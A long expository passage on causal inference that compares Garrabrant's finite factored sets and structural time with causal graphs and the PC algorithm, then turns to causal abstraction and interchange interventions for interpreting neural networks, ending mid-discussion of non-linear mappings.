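The chain in which a variable loses information is a good test case. Let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let Y be 1 if X is odd and 0 if it is even. Let Z be a copy of Y that is wrong with probability 0.1, so P(Z=1) is 0.9 if X is 1 or 3, and 0.1 if X is 0 or 2. As in the copied chain, Y ⊥ Z | X and X ⊥ Z | Y, so no causal graph is a perfect map.

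Two factors are enough for a factored space. Factor 1 has four values and gives X. Factor 2 has two values and records whether the copying went wrong. The set has eight elements, and the histories are:

| Variable | Nothing known | X known | Y known | Z known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | {1} | empty | {1} | {1, 2} |
| Y | {1} | empty | empty | {1, 2} |
| Z | {1, 2} | {2} | {2} | empty |

In the first column, all three histories contain factor 1, so no two variables are independent. With X known, Y's history is empty, so Y and Z are structurally independent. With Y known, X depends on factor 1 and Z on factor 2, so they are structurally independent too. Knowing Z links the two factors, because if Z is 1, either X is odd and the copy was right, or X is even and the copy was wrong. X and Y therefore stay dependent. These are exactly the dependences and independences in the data, so the factored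 space is a perfect map.

The average of two bits works the same way, with one factor for each bit and one for the noise. If the average is one half, each bit determines the other, so each bit's history contains both bit factors, but Z depends only on the noise.

The drawback is that structural time no longer recovers the arrow from X to Y. The two variables have the same history, so each is before the other. A different factorisation can reverse the arrow. If we write X as 2A + Y, where A indicates whether X is in the upper half, we can use A, Y and the copying error as factors. Since all four values of X are equally likely, A and Y are independent, and this space is also a perfect map. But Y's history now contains only the factor Y, while X's contains both A and Y, so Y is strictly before X.

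This is a general feature of structural time. If Y is an exact function of X, whatever determines X also determines Y, so H(Y) is contained in H(X) in every factored space. X can therefore never be strictly before Y, even if X is clearly the cause. In Garrabrant's 2021 formulation, an original and an exact copy are the same partition of the set, so structural time cannot order them.

If an agent such as the umbrella program follows a single forecast, its decision and the forecast have the same history. If it also reads a calendar entry, the decision's history contains both facts, so the decision is strictly after each of them but not strictly after the pair. In both cases, the value the program computes just before acting has the same history as the decision. Factored spaces can represent exact relations, but they cannot separate variables that carry the same information.

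### A card, its suit and its rank

Let A = (U₁, U₂) be a pair of independent background variables, and let B and C be its two coordinates. For example, A could be a card drawn from a full deck, with B its suit and C its rank. The deck is a product of four suits and thirteen ranks, so with a fair draw the suit is independent of the rank.

The suit B and rank C of a drawn card A are independent, and they remain independent given A because the card fixes both. No causal graph is a perfect map of these variables. The natural graph is the fork B ← A → C, since someone draws a card and then reads off its suit and rank, but like any graph in which A is not a collider between B and C, it doesn't imply B ⊥ C. The collider B → A ← C does, but it doesn't imply that B and C are independent given A. The PC algorithm would find B ⊥ C without conditioning on anything and return the collider, with both arrows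 pointing the opposite way from the natural graph.

Histories give the right answer directly. H(B) is {1} and H(C) is {2}, so suit and rank are structurally independent. Both histories are empty given A, so suit and rank are also structurally independent given A. H(A) is {1, 2}, so suit and rank are strictly before the card in structural time. As with parity, the parts come before the whole, whichever way the physical process runs.

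If the ace of spades is removed from the deck, suit and rank are no longer independent, because learning that the card is an ace rules out spades. The remaining 51 cards are not a product of suits and ranks, so, given that the card is one of them, the histories of suit and rank each contain both factors.

### From causal graphs to factored spaces

Any causal graph on variables with finitely many values can be turned into a factored space. Garrabrant and colleagues give each variable one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes can take. The factor holds the value that the variable would take in that case. For the noisy line X → Y → Z from the first section, there are five factors with two values each:

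- x, the value of X;
- y₀ and y₁, the values that Y would take if X were 0 or 1;
- z₀ and z₁, the values that Z would take if Y were 0 or 1.

We can find out what happens in any of the 32 elements by reading off x, using it to choose between y₀ and y₁, and using the result to choose between z₀ and z₁. Because the flip probability is 0.1, y₀ is 1 with probability 0.1 and y₁ is 1 with probability 0.9, and similarly for z₀ and z₁.

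H(X) is {x}, H(Y) is {x, y₀, y₁}, and H(Z) contains all five factors, so structural time gives the order X, Y, Z. If Y is known to be 1, X's history grows to {x, y₀, y₁}, because Y now carries information about all three, while Z's history shrinks to {z₁}. The two histories don't overlap, so X and Z are structurally independent given Y, which agrees with d-separation. In general, two sets of nodes are d-separated in the graph exactly when they are structurally independent in the converted space, and one node is an ancestor of another exactly when it comes strictly before the other in structural time. So any distribution that has a causal graph as a perfect map also has a factored space as one, but the converse is false, as the parity chain shows.

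Because the conversion matches d-separation exactly, it also misses the same independences. For the copied chain, it creates the factors y₀ and y₁ even though y₀ is always 0 and y₁ is always 1. If X is known to be 1, the histories of Y and Z both contain y₁, so the space misses the independence of Y and Z. Omitting factors that never vary fixes this, leaving x, z₀ and z₁ in this example, but it requires knowing which relations are exact.

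*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) describes a similar difference from D-separation, the extended rule for graphs with exact functions. D-separation uses only the fact that a node is some function of its direct causes, whereas a factored space contains the function itself. A factored space therefore also captures the independence that D-separation misses in the earlier example, where D influences A and C, and B is a copy of D. Knowing B fixes D, so only separate sources of noise remain in the histories of A and C, and the two are structurally independent given B.

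### Beyond finite sets

The theory so far covers only finite sets, which excludes temperatures, incomes and averages of real numbers. In 2021 Garrabrant conjectured that the main theorem would still hold if finitely many factors could each take infinitely many values, but expected it to fail with infinitely many factors.

An infinite starting board shows why. Let X record whether every starting cell is alive, and Y whether every starting cell is dead. Each depends on the whole board, so their histories should overlap. But if the starting cells are independent, "all alive" and "all dead" cannot both have positive probability. At least one of X and Y is therefore constant with probability one, so they are independent in every factorising distribution.

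Some histories are also hard to define when there are infinitely many cells. Whether infinitely many starting cells are alive doesn't depend on any particular cell, because changing finitely many cells never changes the answer. There is no smallest set of cells that determines the answer, and no cell belongs to every set that does. Garrabrant suggests that treating this history as empty may be desirable, since by Kolmogorov's zero-one law such an event always has probability zero or one when the cells are independent.

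Mayer's extension allows any number of background variables with any kind of values. The main obstacle is conditioning on a continuous variable Z, because each value of Z has probability zero. Mayer therefore defines the history H(X | Z) as a random set of indices, which assigns a set to every outcome at once, instead of defining a separate history for each value of Z. This random set is unique except on outcomes with total probability zero, as with conditional expectations of continuous variables. Mayer also generalizes the product condition and gives a counterexample showing that it can't always be checked one value of Z at a time.

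The theorem is then that H(X | Z) and H(Y | Z) are disjoint with probability one if and only if X ⊥ Y | Z holds in every distribution that keeps the background variables independent and gives probability zero to every event with probability zero in a chosen reference distribution. The infinite board is no longer a counterexample, because events with probability zero in the reference distribution no longer matter. But structural independence now depends on that distribution as well as on the factors, and Mayer leaves a version without it to future work.

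## Two bits and their exclusive-or: inferring order with factored sets

In the Game of Life example, we knew the factors in advance, because they were the starting cells. With a table of data, we have to infer what the factors could have been. Garrabrant's 2021 paper shows that two columns of bits can be enough to tell which variable comes first, whereas the PC algorithm could only detect that the two are connected.

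Suppose the umbrella program now has an owner who sometimes overrules it. The forecast X is 1, for rain, on 30% of days. On 20% of days, whatever the forecast, the owner does the opposite of what the program decides. Y records whether the umbrella leaves the house. The log contains only X and Y, with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
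| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

Let V be X XOR Y, which is 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. V is 1 with probability 0.14/0.70 = 0.2 when X is 0, and with probability 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 when X is 1, so X and V are independent. Y and V are dependent, because V is 1 with probability 0.10 when Y is 0 and 0.37 when Y is 1. Under Garrabrant's theory, we can infer from the independence of X and V that X is before Y.

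### The proof

In every factored set, if X and V are structurally independent and V is not constant, then X is strictly before Y. The proof uses only histories and the fact that any two of X, Y and V determine the third.

1. Y and V determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V). None is in H(V), because X and V are structurally independent. So H(X) is contained in H(Y).
2. X and Y determine V, so by the same argument H(V) is contained in H(Y).
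3. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. This factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so X is strictly before Y.

Since X and V also determine Y, H(Y) equals the union of H(X) and H(V). In the example, the forecast and the owner's overrides are the independent factors, and the umbrella depends on both.

A causal graph gives the same order if the table includes V as a third column. The only independence is then X ⊥ V, and the PC algorithm returns the collider X → Y ← V. But the algorithm doesn't identify which computed columns to add, and adding all 15 variables that can be defined on four outcomes would cause the same failures as in the copied chain.

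### Models and databases

Garrabrant starts from a sample space Ω, the set of outcomes an observer can tell apart. Here it has four elements, one for each combination of values of X and Y. A model of Ω is a factored set S with a function that assigns an outcome in Ω to each element of S. Several elements of S may map to the same outcome, so a model can contain hidden factors.

The evidence is a database of two lists, the first of independences, such as "A is independent of B given C", and the second of dependences. A model fits the database if every independence on the first list is structural in S and no pair on the second list is structurally independent. According to the database, one variable is before another if the first is strictly before the second in every model that fits.

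If a model fits, so do infinitely many others, because one can always add a factor that does not affect the outcome. Checking models one by one is therefore not enough to establish an order. Adding facts can never overturn a conclusion, because it only eliminates models.

The database for the two bits needs only two entries. The first is that X is independent of V. The second is that V is not independent of itself, which means that V is not constant.

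Garrabrant's second example adds a third bit, Z, and conditional facts. V is still X XOR Y, and the database is:

- X and V are independent;
- given Y, Z is independent of X and of V;
- without conditioning, Z depends on X and on V;
- Y does not determine Z.

These facts imply that X is before Y and Y is before Z. They all hold if Z is a sensor on the umbrella stand that reports Y wrongly 10% of the time. This example is the noisy line from the first section with a biased input and a different first error rate. The PC algorithm could only return X − Y − Z, without arrows.

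As before, the first half of the proof gives H(Y) as the union of H(X) and H(V). For the second half, once Y is known, X and V determine each other. Knowing Y therefore links all the factors in H(Y), and X's history given Y is the whole of H(Y). Z is structurally independent of X given Y, so once Y is known, Z can depend only on factors outside H(Y). But Z depends on X when Y is unknown, so some factor in H(X) must affect Z, and it can do so only by changing Y. Any other factor that can change Y can then change Z too, so H(Z) contains all of H(Y). It also contains at least one more factor, because Z still varies when Y is known.

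Garrabrant shows that the database is consistent by giving a model with 12 elements for the eight outcomes. Its factors are X, V and a hidden factor whose values are "Z is 0", "Z is 1" and "Z copies Y". If these values have probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the model reproduces the faulty sensor exactly.

### Earlier versions of the test

The two-bit test predates factored sets. *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2009) extends models of the form Y = f(X) + N, with noise N independent of X, from continuous to discrete variables. For variables with a cyclic order, such as wind direction or the season, the addition wraps around. For bits, wrap-around addition is exclusive-or, so if f(X) = X, N is the same variable as V. If such a model fits in only one direction, Peters and colleagues prefer that direction by Occam's razor. If it fits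 in both directions or neither, their method gives no answer.

Lee and Spekkens (2015), in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry*, write the test as an equation between probabilities. With p₀₁ for the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1, and so on, X is independent of V exactly when

p₀₀ · p₁₀ = p₀₁ · p₁₁.

In the umbrella table, both sides of the equation equal 0.0336. The equation for the reverse direction, p₀₀ · p₀₁ = p₁₀ · p₁₁, fails because its sides are 0.0784 and 0.0144. Lee and Spekkens credit this test to earlier work on additive noise.

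So for two bits, Garrabrant's argument is more general, although the resulting test is not new. Peters and colleagues assume additive noise and choose the direction in which that assumption holds. Garrabrant allows any function of any hidden factors, and assumes instead that the independence is structural. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Lee and Spekkens as earlier work on independence between functions of variables, and note that it covers only two binary variables.

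The proof also extends beyond bits. If X and Y are hours on a clock, we can replace V with the difference Y − X, counted around the dial, because any two of the three still determine the third. Matthias Mayer generalised both of Garrabrant's examples to groups, algebraic structures with this property, in a bachelor's thesis announced in *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*.

Lee and Spekkens can also draw conclusions when there are no independences. If X is 1 exactly when hidden bits μ and ν are both 1, and Y is 1 exactly when μ and λ are both 1, then p₀₀ · p₁₁ must be greater than p₀₁ · p₁₀. A probability table that violates this inequality rules out the model. Garrabrant suggests looking for similar constraints with factored sets. A model with n two-valued factors has n free probabilities, whereas a distribution over k outcomes has k − 1. If n is smaller than k − 1, the model can produce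 only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible distributions, and the shape of that subset might reveal the factors. The 2021 paper does not develop this idea.

### Fair bits

The umbrella table doesn't strictly rule out a process that runs from Y to X. Someone could first set Y to 1 with probability 0.38, and then make X differ from Y with probability 0.097 if Y is 0 and 0.368 if Y is 1. This gives the same table. Garrabrant's inference rejects this explanation because X would then be independent of V only through a precise coincidence among these three probabilities.

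Inference with factored sets also needs the faithfulness assumption. Observed dependences can be entered in the database directly, because structurally independent variables are independent in every distribution that factorises. Entering an observed independence requires assuming that it is structural and doesn't result from special probabilities of the factors. This assumption fails when the bits are fair.

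Let p be the probability that the forecast is for rain and q the probability of an override. The covariance of Y and V is

q · (1 − q) · (1 − 2p),

which is zero if p is one half. Y is then independent of V, just as X is, and the reverse test passes too. Forecasts that are only nearly fair make the difference hard to detect:

| P(X=1) | P(V=1) if Y=0 | P(V=1) if Y=1 | Rows needed to detect that Y and V are dependent |
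|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.097 | 0.368 | about 100 |
| 0.45 | 0.170 | 0.234 | about 1,600 |
| 0.49 | 0.194 | 0.206 | about 41,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | no number is enough |

(The override rate is 20% throughout, and the row counts are for the same test as in the copied chain. With overrides on only 1% of days, even the first case would need about 1,600 rows.)

Fair bits are common in practice because people create them. Let X record whether a child is above the median height in a group and Y whether the child is above the median age. By the definition of a median, each is 1 for half the children. If 40% are above both medians, then 40% are below both, and 10% fall into each mixed category. Their exclusive-or V is then 1 with probability 0.2 whatever the value of X, and also whatever the value of Y. Taken as structural, the first independence puts height strictly before age and the second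 puts age strictly before height, so no factored set can satisfy both. An analyst who tests V against both X and Y will notice the contradiction, but one who tests only X against V will confidently report that height comes before age. Trials that assign half the patients to each treatment, and datasets balanced so that each class makes up half the rows, have the same problem.

Inferring order is hardest when all four outcomes are equally likely, as with two fair, independent coins. X, Y and V are then pairwise independent, and the set of outcomes has three two-factor factorisations, using X and Y, X and V, or Y and V. Each makes one of the three independences structural and leaves the other two as coincidences, and the data give no reason to prefer any of them. Adding hidden factors doesn't help, because no factored space can make all three independences structural. The same problem arises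 with perfect encryption.

### What "before" means

Even when the inference is sound, X need not cause Y. Lee and Spekkens prove that for any model in which one bit influences another, there is a model with the same distributions in which both respond only to hidden variables. Suppose the weather service sends its forecast separately to the umbrella program and to the log, and X is the entry in the log. Editing the log then has no effect on the umbrella, but the table stays the same and X is still before Y, because X depends only on the forecast while Y also depends on the overrides.

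Inferring a causal arrow from X to Y because X is "before" Y requires a further assumption. If X and Y each have their own independent noise and there are no other variables, they cannot have a hidden common source, so X must influence Y. Mayer takes a similar approach, applying structural independence to structural causal models, and finds a causal direction in a toy setting.

In online discussion of the theory, a critic used envelopes to argue that "before" means only "depends on fewer basic facts". Ten envelopes contain unrelated numbers. Consider three stories:

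- Alice opens three of the envelopes, and Bob opens all ten.
- Alice opens three and tells Bob what is in them, and Bob opens the other seven.
- Bob opens all ten and tells Alice what is in three of them.

In every story, the history of Alice's knowledge consists of three envelopes and that of Bob's consists of ten. Alice's knowledge is therefore strictly before Bob's, even in the third story, where everything she knows comes from him.

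Garrabrant replied that the contents of three envelopes really are before the contents of ten, and that Alice's knowledge is nothing more than its information. Another participant added that this depends on the reports being perfect. If Bob might misreport a number, Alice's knowledge has an additional factor for his errors, so it is no longer before Bob's. This removes the wrong order but doesn't put Bob's knowledge before Alice's, which would be the right one, because Bob's history still contains seven envelopes that Alice's lacks.

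The critic also asked about forgetting. Suppose that in the second story Alice opens an extra envelope and keeps its contents to herself. Her knowledge is then not before Bob's. If she later forgets that envelope, what she still knows is before Bob's, as if forgetting had moved her back in time. Garrabrant answered that what Alice knows after forgetting is a different variable, so no variable has moved. He accepted that this kind of time can disagree with physical time.

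When the critic asked what a scientist could conclude from an inferred "before", Garrabrant said he had no great answer but offered several partial ones. One uses the equivalent definition of "before" in terms of structural independence, which implies that if X is before Y, a source that is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X. Another is that if X is before Y, a process that learns Y will often learn enough to determine X along the way.

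The 2021 paper also treats "before" as a guide to which concepts are basic. Its example adapts Nelson Goodman's "grue". A symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. It is "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" otherwise. Provided the probabilities aren't special, colour and number are both before the grue–bleen distinction, which gives a formal reason to call colour the more primitive concept. This reading suits the umbrella log rather well, because the test classifies "forecast and umbrella disagree" as basic and the umbrella's position as derived, even though the log has no entry for the owner.

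The two approaches disagree about whether a variable is anything more than its information. Garrabrant thinks it isn't, so two variables that always agree count as one, and structural time cannot order an original and its exact copy. A causal graph can still give them separate nodes. Even if the owner never overrides the program, the graph can include an arrow from the forecast to the decision, because falsifying the forecast would change the decision but overriding the decision would not change the forecast.

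One response is that this depends on what we count as possible. If the decision could differ from the forecast, the set of possibilities should include those cases, and the two variables then carry different information. Occasional overrides allowed the test to put the forecast first. If the two could never differ, there is no override to model. Garrabrant was inclined to accept this response, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know what would happen if someone overrode the program for the first time. The log contains no overrides, so the engineer has to add that factor by assumption, and the assumption takes the place of the arrow in a causal graph.

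### Decidability and use on data

Garrabrant's paper left open whether a computer could always determine if a given order follows from a given database. A search through possible models can show that an order does not follow by finding a model that fits the database but lacks that order. But without a limit on how large the models need to be, failing to find such a model does not prove that the order follows. Mayer's thesis proves that inference is decidable, which means that some program always gives the right answer after finitely many steps.

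A decidable problem can still take too long to solve in practice. Three bits have eight outcomes, which give 4,140 possible variables and about 71 billion triples "A, B, given C". Four bits give more than ten billion variables. A practical method would have to select a small number of useful facts, as Garrabrant does by hand in both examples. Garrabrant suggests searching over proofs of the same kind, but considers it unclear whether this could be efficient. The algebraic approach has a similar difficulty. Lee and Spekkens say their procedure is unlikely to scale to many variables, because the memory needed for its central calculation can grow exponentially.

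None of this work on factored sets reports a test on real data. Garrabrant's paper and the later one with colleagues develop the theory without an inference program, and Mayer applies it to the toy setting. Peters and colleagues turned their additive-noise rule into an algorithm and report that it works on synthetic and real datasets. For two bits, that rule is nearly the same test as the factored-set one, but its success is little evidence for the larger claim that one can discover which variables to use from outcomes alone.

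## A neural network and its output: decisions as functions of smaller parts

Suppose a small neural network replaces the umbrella program. It receives the weather data as a list of numbers, computes a second list from the first, a third from the second and so on, and takes the umbrella if the final number is positive. The numbers in between are its activations, and each list of them is a layer. No step is random, so the decision is an exact function of the activations in any one layer. The decision is also a summary of those activations, because many patterns of activations lead to the same decision.

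As with the average of several numbers, no causal graph is then a perfect map of the activations, the decision and a noisy effect of the decision. Interventions raise a separate problem, because setting the decision in a causal graph removes the arrows into it and leaves its causes alone. This makes sense if "the decision" is a later event that someone could block, such as a motor lifting the umbrella. But if "the decision" is only a name for a class of activation patterns, nobody can change it while leaving every activation as it was. A factored space can represent all these levels in one model, but someone who wants to set a summary such as the decision still has to choose which parts to change.

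### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, show with an invented example why that choice matters. Total cholesterol consists of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each is high or low, and the total is medium if exactly one is high. They give two versions of the risk:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk, version 1 | Risk, version 2 |
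|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, a treatment that brings everyone's total to medium produces a risk of 0.1 if it raises HDL and lowers LDL, and 0.8 if it does the reverse. The average risk in the population is 0.48, so the same change in the total can help or harm. The risk among people who already have a medium total is 0.61, which is not the risk under either treatment. A randomised trial of one drug would not expose the problem, because it would produce a single figure and no sign that another drug with the same effect on the total could do the opposite. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They think it would be honest to give the whole range, weight the possibilities by prior probabilities, or answer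 "can't tell".

In version 2, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total, so setting the total to medium gives a risk of 0.3 however one does it. This effect is determinate, but effects on other things may not be. In the same example, HDL also causes a second disease, with a risk of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low, so the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on the treatment.

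Only version 2 violates faithfulness. Given the total, heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL, although the graph has arrows from both of them to heart disease. The usual assumption of faithfulness therefore excludes the cases in which a summary has a well-defined effect. Spirtes and Scheines weaken the assumption to allow these cases, and can then infer the effect of the total in version 2 from observational data. In version 1 their answer is "can't tell". They leave open whether a general algorithm could be both reliable and informative when manipulations may be ambiguous.

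The umbrella network can behave like either version. If its activations affect the world only through the umbrella, it doesn't matter which activation pattern someone uses to set the decision. If they also feed a memory that influences tomorrow's choice, two patterns that both make the network take the umbrella today may have different effects tomorrow.

### Constitution and causation

Philosophers of science call the relation between a whole and the parts that explain it "constitution", and usually distinguish it from causation. In 2007, Carl Craver proposed identifying these parts by changing a part to see if the whole changes, and changing the whole to see if the part changes. Kistler, in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, discusses the objection that the standard requirements on interventions make this impossible, since they demand a change to the whole that does not also directly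 change its parts.

In *Uncovering constitutive relevance relations in mechanisms*, Gebharter (2017) suggested using the PC algorithm on observational data instead. Statistically, a complete set of parts behaves like a complete set of direct causes without noise. The algorithm could therefore search a table containing both wholes and parts, and an analyst who knows which things are physically inside which could then sort the edges into causal and constitutive ones. Gebharter recognised that exact chains violate faithfulness, and so restricted the method to two levels, with no parts of parts.

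Casini and Baumgartner argue in *Constitution and Causal Roles*, a draft of the argument in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution* (2020), that PC already fails with variables at two levels. In one example, a person votes by raising the left hand, the right hand or both. The two hands determine whether there was a vote, and if there was one, which hand went up makes no difference to the outcome. PC therefore disconnects the outcome from the vote and from both hands, as it did with Z in the copied chain.

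Their other main example is an amplifier with two stages. With an input of 2 volts, the first stage doubles the signal and adds 2 volts, and the second quadruples the result and adds 12, for a total gain of 14. Any two of the three gains determine the third, so PC would cut all of them off from the input and from the distortion in the loudspeaker. Casini and Baumgartner also simulated this system 1,000 times with 10,000 rows each, adding two variables to help PC orient the arrows:

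| Search | False edges | False arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Whole and parts, exact total | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| Whole and parts, total with added noise | 1.5% | 10.0% |
| Exact total, scored against a different true graph | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| Whole only | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Parts only | 1.4% | 4.4% |

The first and third rows score the same PC output differently. The first row uses Gebharter's view that only the parts have causes and effects, so an edge between the total gain and the input counts as an error. The third row counts such edges as correct. Whether most of the false edges are really errors therefore depends on the philosophical question of whether wholes have causes and effects. PC also kept these edges only because its statistical tests missed independences that hold exactly. PC found the arrow from the second stage to the total in 26% of the exact datasets and 45% of the noisy ones, which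 is a clearer sign of harm.

The last two rows show their alternative, which never puts a whole and its parts in the same search. One search establishes that the input affects the distortion through the total gain. Another leaves out the total, and any part on a directed path from the input to the distortion counts as a constituent. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can miss constituents. The searches found the relevant paths in only 43% to 62% of the datasets.

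In *How PC Can Discover "Constitution"*, Glymour, Ramsey and Wang defend the PC algorithm and point out that a single part rarely determines the whole. Sulphuric acid must contain sulphur, for example, but sulphur alone isn't sulphuric acid. They simulated a whole that is present exactly when five independent parts are, and PC recovered all five from 1,000 cases. They also describe an earlier project that used a version of PC to recognise carbonate minerals from the light that rocks reflect. That version agreed with experts on the presence of carbonates in 15 of 20 desert samples.

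These successes concern what something is made of. That is rarely in doubt for a neural network, since anyone with access to it can list every activation. It is harder to work out what the whole network does, and on that question Glymour and colleagues concede that PC fails in cases like the copied chain. The two sides are fairly close in practice, because Glymour and colleagues would also leave a variable out of the search if they knew it was defined from others.

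Searching each level separately can also miss causal connections. Suppose HDL and LDL are independent and have the same variance, and a disease score rises with LDL exactly as much as it falls with HDL. Their total is then uncorrelated with the score, so a search that includes only the total may find no connection to the disease, even though both parts influence it. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* warns that a graph over averages need not correspond to the graph over the original variables. It proposes scores for checking whether the independences at the two levels agree.

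### Intervening and summarising in either order

Causal abstraction gives each level its own model and states when the two models agree. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the basic condition in 2017. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, it reads

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every permitted intervention i.

L is the detailed model, H is the high-level one, and Run gives the values of all variables in a model. The function τ summarises a detailed state, and ω translates a detailed intervention into a high-level one. So intervening on the detailed model and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding high-level intervention.

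Total cholesterol fails this test in version 1. "High HDL, low LDL" and "low HDL, high LDL" both translate to "medium total", so the high-level model must predict the same risk for both, but the detailed model gives 0.1 and 0.8. Total cholesterol passes the test in version 2, provided heart disease is the only effect in the model.

A simplified version of a network from Geiger and colleagues shows the condition at work. The network receives four bits and has to answer whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. It has four hidden activations:

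h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The output is 1 if h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄, and 0 otherwise. The high-level algorithm has a variable M₁ for "the first pair matches", M₂ for "the second pair matches", and an answer C that is 1 if M₁ = M₂. The summary assigns M₁ = 1 to the pattern (0, 0) in the first two activations and M₁ = 0 to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and treats the other two activations in the same way for M₂. Now give the network the input 1, 0, 0, 0, and then set h₁ and h₂ to zero:

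| | Activations | Output | M₁ | M₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who had seen only the summary in the first row, and set M₁ to 1, would also have predicted C = 1.

This works only under two restrictions. First, interventions must set h₁ and h₂ together. Setting h₁ alone to zero makes M₁ equal to 1 for some inputs and 0 for others, so it doesn't correspond to a single value of M₁. Second, the summary must exclude the pattern (1, 1), which no input produces. If we extended the rule to "M₁ = 1 whenever h₁ = h₂", setting both to 1 on the input 0, 0, 0, 0 would give an output of 0, while the algorithm predicts 1.

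The general condition does not require M₁ to have a location in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree exactly under interventions even when nothing indicates where the detailed model represents each high-level variable. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern specified these locations with constructive abstraction, which gives each high-level variable its own block of detailed variables, such as h₁ and h₂ for M₁, and allows some detailed variables to belong to no block.

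Other models, developed by Blom and colleagues (2020) and Beckers and colleagues (2023), keep the levels together and add constraints, such as the rule that HDL and LDL always sum to total cholesterol. Garrabrant and colleagues object that these models apply constraints to a fixed list of variables and have no counterpart to d-separation for identifying independences.

### Swapping activations between inputs

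Researchers can't try every intervention on a large network, so they usually use only states that the network reaches by itself. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. They then compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

In the small network, suppose the first input is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second is 1, 1, 0, 1. The output is 0 for both. The second run has h₁ = h₂ = 0, and copying these two values into the first run changes its output to 1. The algorithm also gives 1, because the swap changes M₁ to 1 and M₂ was already 1. Since neither input gives 1 by itself, this result is good evidence that the two activations carry M₁. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

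Trained networks are rarely organised this neatly. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network on the same kind of task with larger inputs and found no sets of neurons that corresponded to the two comparisons. The researchers found the comparisons only after rotating the activations, that is, describing them in new coordinates that each mix many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search finds such a rotation. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that the method trains only the mapping between the network and the algorithm, leaving both unchanged, so that swaps in the new coordinates produce the outputs the algorithm predicts.

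What the search finds depends largely on which mappings it may use. A rotation can only mix activations in fixed proportions. A more flexible mapping might find variables that the network encodes in a more complicated way, but it might also carry out the algorithm itself instead of finding it in the network.

### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping may be any invertible function of a layer, every algorithm for a task matches every network under five conditions:

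- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- each layer retains all the information about the input;
- at each layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The theorem depends heavily on the second condition. If a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can in effect recover the input and compute what the algorithm would have computed from it. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a mapping can be learned from data, so they also tried to learn some.

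The network for the matching-pairs task had three layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, accuracy for the two-comparison algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With flexible mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. Flexible mappings also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. The results did not fully match the theorem, though. For an algorithm that only stores the first of the four inputs, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of mapping, probably because the required function was too complex to learn.

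The second task used Pythia, a family of open language models. In one example, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi then gave it to someone, and must supply the name "Juana". The algorithm's one internal variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a flexible mapping matched the algorithm to it with nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Sutter and colleagues could also match the algorithm to the models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

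Perhaps the most telling experiment is one where Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer. Let a, b and c each record whether a pair matches. One can compute the same result as "(a and b) or (b and c)" or, more simply, as "b and (a or c)". The researchers trained one network to hold the intermediate results of the first method in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second. Rotations distinguished the two methods, with perfect accuracy for the method each network had learned and about 75% and 65% for the other. With flexible mappings, the two methods were almost indistinguishable.

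### What counts as a good mapping

Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem to an old puzzle in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if running a program only requires some correspondence between physical states and program states, practically any object runs any program. The usual answer was that the correspondence must also respect causes and counterfactuals. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough, because its mappings correctly predict the effects of interventions.

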